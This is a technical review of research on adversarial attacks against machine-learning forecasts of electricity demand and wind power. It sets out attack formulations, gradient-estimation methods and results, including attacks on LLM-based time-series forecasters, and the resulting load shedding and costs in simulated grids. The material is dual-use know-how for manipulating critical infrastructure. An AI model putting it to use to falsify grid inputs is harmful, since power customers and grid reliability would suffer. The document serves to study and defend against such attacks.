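# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning forecasts of electricity demand and renewable generation

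## How power systems use forecasts, and what it means to attack one

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so a power grid has to produce what its customers use at every moment. Many power plants need hours to start, so the system operator, which runs the grid, decides a day ahead which plants to switch on. It relies on a demand forecast, which predicts how much electricity the region will use in each hour, and on forecasts of wind and solar output. All of these depend on the weather. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts from weather data, which usually come from outside companies or agencies. Someone who slightly falsified those data could shift the forecasts and therefore the schedule of power plants. Customers pay for unneeded plants if the demand forecast is too high. If it is too low, the operator has to find replacement power quickly and, in the worst case, cut off some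 customers (load shedding). Since the late 2010s, researchers have used computer experiments to study how far forecasts can be shifted and how much of this harm would follow.

### From the weather feed to the forecast

Forecasting begins with a weather feed, a stream of forecasts or measurements from an outside supplier. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a staff procedure valid through December 2025, describes the New England operator's process in unusual detail. Three commercial weather services each supply 207 numbers for each hour, covering nine quantities at 23 locations. The quantities are temperature, dew point, wind, cloud, rain, sunlight and a few indices built from them. A human forecaster compares the services, checks each one's accuracy over the past seven days, and chooses the input. Several models then run side by side, including neural networks and a method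 that looks for similar days in the past. The forecaster weights their outputs, a colleague reviews the result, and the operator publishes it at 05:30 and again at 09:30. Three more companies predict the output of rooftop solar panels, which reduces the demand the grid must meet.

NYISO, the grid operator in neighboring New York, uses a simpler method. It forecasts each of eleven zones with a neural network combined with linear regression, using proprietary data from its weather vendor, and then adds up the zone forecasts.

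A single region may rely on dozens of private wind and solar forecasts and one central forecast, some of them perhaps drawing on the same weather model. In PJM, the market that covers all or part of thirteen eastern states and Washington, D.C., the owner of a wind or solar plant with a capacity commitment must offer at least the output in its own hourly forecast, which it may make or buy. If the owner has several forecasts, it uses the one nearest the median, and if it has none, it can use PJM's, according to PJM's *Manual 11* (2025).

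### Where the operator's forecast enters the market

In a market based on bids, the next day's schedule and prices come from offers and bids rather than directly from the operator's demand forecast. In PJM, sellers offer their plants at stated prices by 11:00, and the companies that supply customers bid for the energy they want to buy. PJM's software then chooses the cheapest set of plants that satisfies the bids and the targets for reserve, which is spare capacity held ready for forecast errors and breakdowns. This choice of which plants will be on in each hour is called unit commitment. Before 13:30 PJM posts the schedules and prices, and both are financially binding. At 14:15, after the next day's prices are settled, PJM runs a second commitment using its own updated demand forecast and adds plants if the first appears to leave too little capacity.

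PJM's forecast does affect bidding in one small way. PJM caps each buyer's bids at 1.3 times that buyer's share of the forecast peak, or at the share plus 10 MW if that is more. The forecast would have to be about 23% too low before the cap stopped a large buyer from bidding for its true share of the peak.

California has the same two steps, with more exceptions. Under CAISO's *Fifth Replacement Electronic Tariff* (2026), the rulebook of the California Independent System Operator, the forward market clears supply against the demand that buyers bid. A later process, residual unit commitment, compares the cleared supply with the operator's forecast and procures capacity to close the gap. The forecast also determines how much reserve the forward market must buy. Falsely high and falsely low forecasts have different effects because the residual process may not shut down a plant that the forward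 market has scheduled. A falsely high forecast brings in unneeded plants, while a falsely low one leaves the forward schedule in place but reduces reserves and hides any shortfall in what buyers bid.

Two northeastern operators use their forecasts within the day-ahead market. NYISO (2011) described "Forecast Passes" in its market run, which commit enough plants to meet its forecast. New England went further on 1 March 2025 with a Forecast Energy Requirement, under which its market must secure enough physical supply to cover the operator's forecast, whatever buyers have bid. ISO New England cites a North American reliability standard that requires it to plan each day for expected demand. Energy sold by physical plants counts towards the requirement, and so does a new product, capacity that can respond within an hour. Plants earn a separate price for helping to meet the requirement.

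The requirement has a large effect on prices. In *An Assessment of the Day-Ahead Ancillary Services Market* (2026), ISO New England's Internal Market Monitor explained that it draws more supply into the market, which lowers the ordinary energy price, while the two prices together cover the cost of the more expensive plants. Payments tied to the requirement came to about $1 billion in the first year, or 9% of total energy and reserve costs. Much of that replaced money that plants would have earned through the ordinary price or came with the new reserve products; the monitor's simulations put the net cost of the whole reform at $974 million. The requirement also changes which plants run. In a presentation titled *Day-Ahead Ancillary Services*, Withers (2026), an economist at the operator, reported that the market commits more slow-starting plants in stressed conditions than the old design would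 have. The rule that bids set the day-ahead price holds for PJM and largely for California, but a study that applied it to New England today would misdescribe that market.

Bids also depend on forecasts. A company that buys power for its customers has to predict how much they will use, and it probably uses the same weather data as the operator. An attacker who falsified a source that many buyers share could change their bids and the price, while one who reached only the operator's feed would mostly disrupt the later reliability commitment.

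On the day itself, the operator adjusts the running plants to meet demand at the lowest cost, a process called economic dispatch. PJM recalculates its prices every five minutes. It charges or pays for deviations from the day-ahead schedule at the real-time price, so forecast errors have financial consequences. For example, if a buyer has bought 1,000 MWh for one hour at $40 per MWh and its customers use 1,050 MWh, it pays $40,000 for the scheduled energy and, if the real-time price has risen to $90, another $4,500 for the extra 50 MWh.

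Morales, Muñoz and Pineda (2021), in *Prescribing net demand for two-stage electricity generation scheduling*, reduced generation scheduling to two optimization problems. The first schedules inflexible plants to meet a single predicted value of net demand (demand minus wind and solar output). The second keeps that schedule fixed and uses flexible plants to correct any imbalance once the true value is known. Buying power at short notice to cover a shortfall usually costs a different amount from cutting back a surplus, so two forecasts that miss by the same number of megawatts can lead to very different costs. For the same reason, the most accurate forecast may not produce the cheapest schedule. Morales and colleagues note that Californian operators sometimes adjust the demand forecast by hand to get more flexible capacity online.

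### The forecaster as a function, and its errors

For an attacker, the forecaster is a function with some inputs within reach. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

L̂(t+k) = f_θ( X(t−H), …, X(t) )

L̂(t+k) is the predicted demand k hours ahead, with k from 1 to 24 in most short-term work. Each X contains the demand recorded at one time step, the temperatures, and indicators such as the hour, the weekday and whether it is raining. H sets how far back the model's inputs go. θ stands for the parameters, which the operator fits by minimizing the function's errors on past data. The temperatures are historical records during fitting, but in daily use they are weather forecasts from an outside source. Chen and colleagues let their attacker change these weather forecasts.

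Two error measures recur throughout the literature. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average size of the hourly errors, each as a percentage of that hour's true demand. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, in megawatts, so it gives large errors more weight. If true demand is 1,000 MW in each of four hours, a forecast that misses by 10 MW every hour has a MAPE of 1% and an RMSE of 10 MW. A forecast that is perfect for three hours and misses by 40 MW in the fourth also has a MAPE of 1%, but its RMSE is 20 MW. An operator with 30 MW of reserves could cover every error in the first forecast but not the 40 MW error in the second.

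Neither measure shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, though the cost depends on it. Attack results can also be misread because the amount an attack shifts a forecast is not the same as the forecast's final error. If the original forecast was already too high by 2% of demand, an attack that lowers it by 3% of demand leaves it only 1% too low, accidentally improving the forecast. An attack that raises it by the same amount leaves it 5% too high.

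### Kinds of attack

An attacker can falsify the data a model receives when it is in use or the data it learned from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, use the standard terms "evasion" for altering the inputs of a trained model and "poisoning" for contaminating its training data. An input altered to mislead a model is an adversarial example, and the alteration is an adversarial perturbation. In the older literature on regression, "data integrity attack" usually means falsifying the load history used to fit the model, which is a kind of poisoning.

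A false temperature in tomorrow's weather feed affects only the forecasts that use it, but a false record in the training history can distort the model's parameters and spoil forecasts made from accurate weather data until someone refits the model on clean data. Recent demand is both a live input and training data, so a false demand record can do both kinds of damage. How soon a corrupted training record affects forecasts depends on how often the operator refits the model. NYISO re-estimates its day-ahead models once a year, while ISO New England runs some neural networks that rely mostly on the last two days.

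Studies also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate exactly how each input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the parameters are hidden. Chen and colleagues considered one black-box attacker who trains a substitute model on similar historical data, and another who has no such data but can query the real model a limited number of times and see its outputs. White-box results are most useful for estimating the worst case, while black-box results are closer to what an outsider could do. Even a black-box attacker still needs some way to alter the data, which experiments generally assume.

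The perturbation limit is the largest change the attacker may make. Chen and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimization problem in which the attacker chooses false temperatures that push the forecast as far as possible in one direction, while keeping the difference between true and false temperatures below a limit ε. The limit can apply to the number of values changed, their total change, or the largest single change, as in "no temperature may move by more than 4°F." Larger changes are expected to trip the operator's data checks. In most experiments, though, the limit is an assumption about those checks, and the size of the result depends heavily on it. A targeted attack steers the forecast towards a chosen value or daily shape, which is harder than making it wrong in any direction.

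### Three weights

A small example shows why some forecasts change more than others when attackers face the same limit. Suppose a linear forecaster multiplies the temperatures at three stations by weights of 40, −25 and 30 MW per degree, and an attacker can change each temperature by at most one degree.

If the attacker raises all three by one degree, the forecast moves by

40 − 25 + 30 = 45 MW.

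If the attacker instead raises the first and third and lowers the second, every term pushes the same way:

40 + 25 + 30 = 95 MW.

No single temperature has changed by more than before, yet the forecast has moved more than twice as far.

Whether this reveals a fault in the model depends on how real demand responds to temperature. If each degree of warming at a station really adds 15 MW, one degree at all three stations raises demand by 45 MW, and an accurate model will forecast that increase. When an attacker falsely reports the same warming, the forecast is wrong by 45 MW because the weather data is wrong, and any accurate model would make the same error. This 45 MW change in the forecast is the justified response. Training the network to remove it would make forecasts worse on days that really are warm. Only better weather data, or a check that catches the false data, would help.

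The second pattern is another matter. If the first and third stations really did warm by a degree while the second cooled by one, demand would rise by 15 − 15 + 15 = 15 MW. The model's answer is 95. The other 80 MW is excess response, movement that the physics of demand does not support. (The excess is more than the 50 MW that separates the two attacks, because the second pattern is also one to which real demand would hardly react.)

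A model can have such odd weights and still be accurate because nearby stations tend to warm and cool together. If their temperatures always changed by the same amount, the weights 40, −25 and 30 would give the same forecasts as 15, 15 and 15, since both sets add up to 45, and no test on historical data could distinguish the two models. But an attacker who can alter each reading by up to one degree could move the first model's forecast by as much as 95 MW, compared with 45 MW for the second. Accuracy on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack.

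Unusual weights do not prove that a forecast's response is excessive either. The second station might serve a town with electric heating on a cold day, where one degree of warming actually cuts demand by 25 MW, and all 95 MW would then be justified. Judging whether a response is excessive requires knowing how demand itself responds to temperature, so a report that "two degrees moved the forecast by 5%" is not enough.

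Adding inputs can let an attacker move the forecast further, depending on how the modeller fits the weights. In any linear model, raising every input by one degree moves the forecast by the sum of the weights. Raising some inputs and lowering others by one degree, so that every change pushes the forecast the same way, moves it by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Past data determine the first sum fairly well, because general warming and cooling happen all the time, but they constrain the second much less. If ten inputs have weights that still add up to 45 MW per degree, but half are 20 MW too high, at 24.5, and half are 20 MW too low, at −15.5, the uniform change still moves the forecast by 45 MW while the attacker's chosen changes move it by 200 MW. With a hundred inputs and the same 20 MW of scatter, the figures are 45 and 2,000 MW. This is an extreme case, because real fitting methods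 usually shrink the weights as inputs are added. If the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, the attacker can move the hundred-input forecast by about 630 MW. If it shrinks until no weight is negative, the attacker can do no more than the uniform change does.

An attacker's freedom also depends on how the data are processed before they reach the model. Attackers have less freedom than the 207 hourly numbers in New England's feed suggest, because ISO New England's neural networks use recent demand and one composite temperature index, which changes with the season. NYISO averages readings from its weather stations into zones, using fixed weights based partly on population. If an attacker can change each station's reading by at most one degree, the weighted average can also change by at most one degree, and raising one reading while lowering another cancels out. Averaging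 removes differences between stations, but not false patterns across the hours of the day or across temperature, humidity and cloud.

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each input, but the same reasoning applies to small changes. Itron, which sells forecasting software, notes that one can compute the slopes of a neural demand model at each observation. These slopes serve the same purpose as the weights 40, −25 and 30, but they change with the hour and the weather and become unreliable for large perturbations. A white-box attacker can compute them directly from the model, while a black-box attacker has to estimate them.

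To measure the excess in a real forecaster, an experimenter could compare the attack with a uniform shift of the same size, applied in every hour and place, and see how much further the attack moves the forecast. A tougher comparison would use weather errors that actually occur. ISO New England's *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (2026) contains most of what this requires, though the operator built it to describe ordinary uncertainty. It uses past weather-forecast errors to create realistic weather scenarios and runs them through the operator's demand models. If a one-degree adversarial pattern moved the forecast much further than any realistic scenario of the same size, that would be good evidence of excess response. If it did not, the problem would lie mostly with the weather data.

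## Experiments that falsify the inputs of neural demand forecasters

Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and they ran the earliest attack experiments to find out whether the neural networks entering power systems had the same weakness. These experiments did not try to separate excess response from justified response.

### An office building in Seattle

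Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, simulated a year of energy use in a twelve-storey office building. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the building's consumption from two hours of data, including thermostat settings and occupancy. This type of network processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. Their attacker trained a substitute network, used it to find the 10% of inputs that most affected the error, and changed those inputs in a single step. On a week of test data, the forecaster's MAPE rose from 5.3% to 25.9% with the smallest perturbation and to 55.4% with the largest. Zhang and colleagues, in their review of machine learning in power grids, credit this paper with first raising the question of whether machine learning in power systems is vulnerable.

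It is hard to judge how small these perturbations were. At the largest setting, temperatures differed from their true values by 1.9% on average and occupancy by 12.4%. A percentage of a temperature depends on the scale, so 1.9% of 70°F is 1.3°F, but 1.9% of the same temperature in Celsius is about 0.7°F. If the averages include the inputs that the attacker left alone, the altered inputs moved much further than these averages. Some change in the forecast was also reasonable, because a real change in a building's thermostat settings does change its energy use.

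### Swiss demand and false temperatures

A year later Chen and colleagues attacked demand forecasts for the whole of Switzerland, this time through the weather feed. Their attacker solves this problem:

minimize γ · f_θ( X̃(t−H), …, X̃(t) )

subject to ‖T̃(t−i) − T(t−i)‖ ≤ ε for i = 0, …, H

T(t−i) contains the true temperatures at one time step, and T̃(t−i) contains the false ones that replace them in the model's input X̃. The attacker sets γ to 1 to lower the forecast and to −1 to raise it. The double bars denote the size of the change, which in the experiments is the largest change to any single temperature.

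No formula gives the best false temperatures for a neural network, so the attacker improves them in small steps. Chen and colleagues first fold the limit into the objective:

ℓ = γ · f_θ(X̃) − β · log( ε − ‖T̃ − T‖ )

As the change approaches ε, the number inside the logarithm approaches zero and the second term grows without bound, which keeps the attacker inside the limit. The weight β determines how early this penalty starts to matter. Each step is then

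T̃ ← T̃ − α · sign( ∇ℓ )

where ∇ℓ lists the slope of ℓ with respect to each temperature, and α is the size of the step. The rule ignores how steep each slope is and keeps only its sign.

For the forecaster with weights of 40, −25 and 30 MW per degree, an attacker who wants a higher forecast can raise the first and third temperatures by 0.1 degrees and lower the second by 0.1, which adds 9.5 MW. Ten such steps add 95 MW, the maximum for a one-degree limit. Because the limit applies to each temperature separately, the attacker can use all of it on every temperature, whether the slope is steep or shallow. This method finds the worst case in a linear model, but a neural network's slopes change as its inputs change, so the attacker recomputes them at every step and may still miss the worst case. The damage in such experiments is therefore a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could do within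 the same limit.

A black-box attacker takes the same steps but has to get the slopes some other way. One with a substitute network attacks that network and feeds the resulting temperatures to the real forecaster, which works if the two have similar slopes. One with query access uses "gradient estimation", trying each temperature slightly raised and then slightly lowered:

slope ≈ [ f_θ(T̃ + δ) − f_θ(T̃ − δ) ] / 2δ

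That takes two queries per temperature per step. If a model took 24 hourly temperatures for each of ten cities as input, a single step would need 480 queries, which a commercial forecasting service might well notice.

Chen and colleagues trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and archived day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities, holding back a fifth of the data for validation and testing. They used a feed-forward network, which takes all its inputs at once; a recurrent network; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information better over long sequences. Altering each temperature by up to 4°F raised average errors six- to eightfold.

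| Network | MAPE, clean data | MAPE, substitute model | MAPE, estimated slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

In further tests on the recurrent network, gradient estimation did about as much damage as a white-box attack, and attacks that lowered the forecast usually caused larger percentage errors than attacks that raised it. The substitute-model column is limited evidence of what an outsider could do, because the substitute learned from exactly the same data as the forecaster and belonged to the same family of networks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack.

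### How much of the shift was a correct response?

Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the change in the forecasts was a justified response to the altered temperatures and how much was excess. They could have done so by raising every temperature by 4°F, or by changing each one at random within the limit. Their code is published, so either test should be easy to run.

When changes to the temperature inputs were limited to 1°F, the recurrent network's forecast still moved by more than 500 MW in some hours. By a rough estimate, a real change of one degree probably explains less than half of that movement. Swiss demand in the study ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 MW. If each degree really changed demand by 500 MW, six degrees would account for that entire 3,000 MW range, which also includes the differences between night and day, weekday and weekend, and summer and winter. Swiss temperatures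 often vary by more than six degrees within a day.

The averages are less clear. An attacked forecast's error cannot exceed its clean error plus the distance the attack moved it, so even the LSTM's forecasts under the weaker attack moved by at least 7.5% of demand on average (9.04 minus 1.51). At 8,000 MW that is 600 MW for four degrees, or 150 MW per degree, and a change of 20 degrees would span the whole range of demand. This still looks like a larger response than real demand would show. But the estimate assumes that demand responds equally to every degree, and electric heating and cooling can make it respond much more strongly on very cold or hot days. The paper's results give good reason to suspect that the excess is large, but its size can't be calculated from them.

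### What the errors did to seven generators

To estimate the operational damage, Chen and colleagues scheduled seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. They based unit commitment on the falsified forecast plus a 3% reserve, then ran economic dispatch to meet the real demand using only the generators that were on.

With the 4°F limit and forecasts lowered for ten weeks, the simulated system shed load on 19 of 70 days (27%) under the substitute-model attack and 22 days (31%) under gradient estimation. The running plants could not change their output as fast as demand changed on 90% and 86% of days, respectively. The small reserve explains much of the load shedding. At a forecast of 8,000 MW, a 3% reserve is 240 MW, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. In one example, the false forecast kept a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the capacity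 of the others.

Raising the forecast increased costs instead. In a three-week test, small perturbations mostly added start-up costs. Larger ones sometimes changed the whole schedule, and on some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that was the extra cost for a full day, the perturbations added between $290,000 and $360,000 to a normal daily cost of $1.7 million.

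The shedding rates are probably too high for a real system. In the simulation, nobody corrects the schedule during the day. A real operator who saw demand running 1,000 MW above the forecast at eight in the morning would start fast plants or buy imports before noon. The generators are also very large for the system, averaging 1,700 MW each, so a wrong forecast can remove a fifth of the supply at once. Chen and colleagues report a 90% figure for ramp violations under attack but give no figure for clean forecasts. With so few plants, some violations might have occurred without the attack.

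Omitting the transmission network may bias the result the other way, because a congested line can keep spare power from the customers who need it. An extended study from 2019 included a network. The simulation also uses the operator's forecast to set the day-ahead schedule directly, which does not happen in PJM.

### A handful of weather readings

The Swiss attacker could alter every temperature, whereas Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, looked for the few weather readings that matter most. They trained an LSTM and a hybrid network to predict the loads of American restaurants, hotels, apartments and houses. Each forecast uses 72 hours of data with four weather variables, or 288 weather readings. At each step, the attacker ranks these readings by gradient and changes only the top few.

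Falsifying ten entries per step considerably increased the LSTM's mean squared error. On the paper's scale, the error rose by 1.2 to 2.3 for the four building types classed as commercial and by 0.1 to 0.35 for three types of housing. Falsifying up to a hundred entries less than tripled the increase in every case, so much of the model's sensitivity was to a small part of the input.

Chao and colleagues also report that their sparse attack did two to three times as much damage as a conventional one. This cannot be a general advantage of sparsity, because an attacker who may change every entry can always choose to change only ten. The conventional attack must have been restricted in some other way or have searched badly. The sparse attack may also have altered more than ten entries in all, because the algorithm selects ten entries afresh at every step.

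The gap between commercial buildings and housing raises the same problem as the Swiss results. Chao and colleagues suggest that commercial loads may depend more on the weather. If so, an accurate model should show part of the greater sensitivity found for commercial loads.

### False meter readings and general-purpose forecasters

An attacker could also falsify the live readings of recent demand, which come from meters and substations. If every reading over the past week is 2% too high, a sensible forecaster will predict about 2% too much, and any error beyond that is more than the false readings justify.

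Recent experiments on live readings mostly concern a new kind of forecaster, a large model that has already learned from other data. The user gives it recent readings and asks it to continue the series, instead of fitting a network to one region's history. Some of these forecasters use language models. LLMTime writes the readings as digits and has a model such as GPT-4 continue the text, while Time-LLM converts readings into a form that an unchanged language model can process. Others, including TimeGPT and Google's TimesFM, learned directly from time series.

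Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked several such models using only queries. Their attacker adds a small random disturbance to the readings, checks whether the forecast moves towards a chosen target, and uses the result to decide whether to raise or lower each reading. The target is random noise with the same average and spread as the input, so a successful attack makes the forecast lose its daily pattern. Each reading could move by 2% of the dataset's average.

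The effects on electricity data were modest. On two datasets from electrical transformers in China, the average absolute error rose by 3% to 23% for the forecasters built on language models, by 3% to 5% for TimeGPT, and by 2% to 5% for two conventional networks. Unlike the Swiss study, this one used random noise as a control, matched in size to the attack. On one transformer dataset, noise raised the error of the GPT-4 forecaster by 13% and the attack raised it by 22%. Noise raised the error of the LLaMa 2 forecaster slightly more than the attack did on the same data. These language models are now several generations old. The standard target in the transformer data is also oil temperature, not demand.

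Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, ran the same attack on actual hourly demand records from PJM's Northern Illinois area and from Romania. They report average absolute errors in scaled units, where 1 is roughly the standard deviation of demand.

| Forecaster | Illinois, clean | Illinois, attacked | Romania, clean | Romania, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
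| TimeGPT | 0.282 | 0.448 | 0.154 | 0.423 |
| Time-LLM | 0.480 | 0.555 | 0.403 | 0.534 |
| TimesFM | 0.257 | 0.425 | 0.208 | 0.397 |

The attack nearly tripled TimeGPT's error in Romania but raised Time-LLM's by only a third, the smallest percentage increase of the three forecasters. Time-LLM was so much less accurate before the attack that it still had the largest error afterward. An operator who chose the forecaster with the smallest percentage increase would therefore have picked the least accurate one, with or without the attack.

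If the attack's limit of 0.2 is in the same scaled units as the errors, these results can be compared with the effect of a uniform shift. Adding 0.2 to every reading would move a sensible forecast by about 0.2. The query-only attack raised TimesFM's error by 0.17 in Illinois and 0.19 in Romania, so a uniform shift might have done nearly as much. A uniform shift would not explain TimeGPT's increase of 0.27 in Romania, or the effect of a white-box attack that raised TimesFM's Illinois error from 0.257 to 0.665. The white-box attack must have moved the forecast by at least 0.41 on average, about twice as far as a uniform shift would have moved it.

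Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report some much larger effects in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, which tested attacks on six pretrained forecasters using eight datasets. On a dataset of 370 customers' electricity use, a white-box attack increased the error of a smaller version of TimesFM by 27 times its clean value, but increased the errors of three other models by less than a third. TimesFM's clean error was already 27% of consumption, so the attacked forecasts would have missed by roughly seven times the customers' actual use, which is far too inaccurate for scheduling power plants. The limits on the attack were also generous. At the highest setting, the attacker could change the readings by a full standard deviation, if the readings were standardized first.

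A small increase in error in the same study may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. The white-box attack raised the error of the TimeMoE forecaster on electricity data by 19%, while a black-box attack raised it by 37%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can do everything that an outsider can, so the white-box method must have failed to find the worst perturbation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradients the attack uses. They could not run the white-box attack on two other models, which convert readings into discrete categories.

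They found that the latest readings usually had the most influence. Giving a model 512 past readings instead of 128 made its forecasts from unaltered data more accurate, but raised the error under attack more than sevenfold when the attacker could alter half of the readings. In targeted attacks across all datasets, those on TimesFM closed 58% to 80% of the gap to a target that scaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast, but only 27% to 47% when the target changed just part of it. With some other models, attempts to change one part moved the forecast further from the target. An attacker would probably find it easier to raise the forecast for a whole day than to move a single evening peak.

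Ma and colleagues propose a check that uses the flexibility of these models to forecast from several thinned-out versions of the input, such as every third reading, and raises an alarm if the forecasts disagree. A perturbation fitted to the full sequence tends to lose its effect when readings are missing, while a real daily pattern survives. In their main test on Illinois demand with TimesFM, the check missed at most 1% of attacks and flagged 3.9% of clean inputs. At that rate, an operator who makes one forecast a day would get about 14 false alarms a year.

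The check detects excess response, so it can miss false data. If every reading were 5% too high, for example, the thinned-out versions would still agree with one another. Ma and colleagues found that the check worked just as well against an attack that altered only 40% of the readings, but they did not test an attack optimized to evade it.

### Attacks in real time

An attacker on a live data stream has to act before later readings arrive. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *INTARG*, using minute-by-minute electricity data from one household and from 25 houses in the Austin area of Texas. Their forecaster predicts the next minute's value and a range that should contain it. The attacker knows the model fully but alters the input only when this range is wide by recent standards, which is less than 10% of the time.

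When the attacker chose which moments to alter, the RMSE at those moments was up to 2.17 times as large for the single household, and 2.42 times as large in Texas, as when the attacker altered a similar share of the data without choosing the moments. These ratios compare the two attacks with each other, not with clean forecasts.

These results are doubtful even as a comparison between attacks. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign that the model is confident, but a wide range normally means it is uncertain. Their attacker therefore seems to pick moments, many of them demand peaks, when the forecast would have been poor anyway. The results fit this explanation. In the Texas data, tripling the perturbation in the simplest attack raised the selective attacker's error only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the other attacker's error rose from 0.098 to 0.161. If the false data had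 caused most of the selective attacker's error, tripling the perturbation should have raised that error more. The error on clean data at the same moments would settle the question, but the paper does not report it.

### What these experiments cannot show

In all of these experiments the attacker can already change the inputs, so the results don't measure how likely an attack is. The experiments also leave out most of the checks a false number would have to pass before it affected a published forecast. Chen and colleagues judged that their false temperatures looked enough like the true ones to escape an operator's notice, but they did not test this on any operator or detection system. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that false data in a power system have to get past automated detectors as well as people. In New England, the data would also have to get past a forecaster who compares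 three weather services and several models.

The forecasters are also stand-ins, which researchers built or downloaded and fed public data. A real operator's model, with different inputs and its own way of averaging them, might show much less excess response than the Swiss networks did, or more. Only a test on that model, with the operator's data processing in place, could show which.

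## Experiments on wind and solar power forecasters

The demand experiments did not establish how much of the change in each forecast was justified, because nobody knows exactly how a region's demand responds to a degree of warming. This is easier to judge for wind power. Turbine manufacturers publish power curves, which give a turbine's output at each wind speed. Researchers can use these curves to calculate the most that a small change in wind speed could alter output, and any larger change in the forecast is unjustified.

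The dangerous direction of error is also reversed from that in demand forecasts. Other plants have to meet the demand that wind and solar don't, so a falsely high wind forecast leaves too few of them running, just as a falsely low demand forecast would.

### What half a meter per second can do

The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so twice the speed carries eight times the power. A turbine produces nothing in very light wind, then follows a roughly cubic curve, and levels off at its rated power, often at around 12 meters per second. In a storm it slows down or stops. For an idealized turbine that follows the cube exactly up to 12 m/s, an extra 0.5 m/s has these effects:

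| Wind speed | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 3.7% of rated power | 5.3% | +1.6 points |
| 8 m/s | 29.6% | 35.5% | +5.9 points |
| 11 m/s | 77.0% | 88.0% | +11.0 points |
| 14 m/s | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Real power curves level off gradually near full output, so their steepest part is slightly less steep. If a forecaster has learned this curve well, how far an attacker can shift the forecast depends on the weather. Small changes to the wind speed input have little effect when the air is nearly still or turbines are already at full output, and in a strong wind the attacker can only lower the forecast. A national forecast should respond less than the steepest part of the curve suggests, because the country's turbines are never all in an 11 m/s wind at once.

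The curve also explains why wind studies usually give errors as a percentage of installed capacity. At 4 m/s, the extra half meter per second raises output by 42% but adds very little power.

### Three goals for an attacker

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, so an attacker wants either any wrong label or a particular one. A forecast can be wrong by any amount, and *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) proposed three categories of attack on forecasts. In each, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, within a set limit, to the true input x. The true output is y, and L measures the distance between two series, for example as a mean squared error.

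An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

maximize L( f(x + δ), y )

A semi-targeted attack does the same but keeps the forecast within bounds a and b:

maximize L( f(x + δ), y ) subject to a ≤ f(x + δ) ≤ b

A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to a series y_adv that the attacker has chosen:

minimize L( f(x + δ), y_adv )

An untargeted attacker cannot control the size of the error and may produce a forecast so implausible that the operator rejects it, a problem that setting bounds on the forecast avoids. Heinrich and colleagues also class attacks that only push a forecast up or down as semi-targeted, a category that includes the attacks in Chen and colleagues' Swiss demand experiments. A targeted attack suits someone who needs a particular error, such as an overestimate of evening wind power, perhaps to profit from its effect on prices.

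All three use much the same search as the Swiss experiments. For the semi-targeted attack, Heinrich and colleagues subtract a large penalty whenever the forecast leaves the permitted band.

### A national forecast and ten wind farms

Heinrich and colleagues attacked two kinds of model that forecast the next eight hours. The national model predicts Germany's total onshore wind output from maps of forecast wind speed. Each map has 100 by 85 cells, each 10 km across. The model estimates the output in a given hour from the maps for that hour and the four before it, which together contain 42,500 wind speeds. The network is a ResNet-34, a convolutional design from image recognition that applies the same small filters across the whole map.

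The farm model is an LSTM that predicts a single wind farm's output from its measured output over the past 12 hours and one forecast wind speed for each of the next eight hours. Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian farms. The attacker knew both models fully but could change only the forecast wind speeds, so it could alter only eight numbers for each farm forecast.

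The attack could change each wind speed by at most about 0.5 m/s. Using the power curve of the Enercon E-115, a common German turbine, Heinrich and colleagues calculated that a real change of this size should never alter output by more than 10% of rated power. They also tried random noise of the same size, keeping the most harmful of 100 random draws. They then repeated everything on models that had undergone adversarial training, which fits a model to inputs perturbed to be as harmful as possible. The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity.

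| Model | Training | Clean | Random noise | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Ordinary | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |
| National | Adversarial | 6.22% | 6.21% | 7.77% |
| Farm | Ordinary | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Farm | Adversarial | 13.24% | 13.29% | 14.99% |

The attack raised the national model's error from 5.24% to 46.18%, so it must have moved the forecasts by at least 41% of capacity on average. The turbine's power curve accounts for at most 10%, so more than three-quarters of the movement was excess. The 10% figure excludes storm shutdowns, but they are too rare to change this. The attack on the national model is the clearest demonstration of excess response in these experiments.

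For a fleet of 50 GW, slightly smaller than Germany's onshore fleet at the time, an error of 46% is 23 GW. Most of this error probably came from forecasting too much wind power, which is more dangerous than forecasting too little. German onshore turbines produce roughly a fifth of their capacity on average, so lowering every forecast to zero would usually cause an error of only about 20%.

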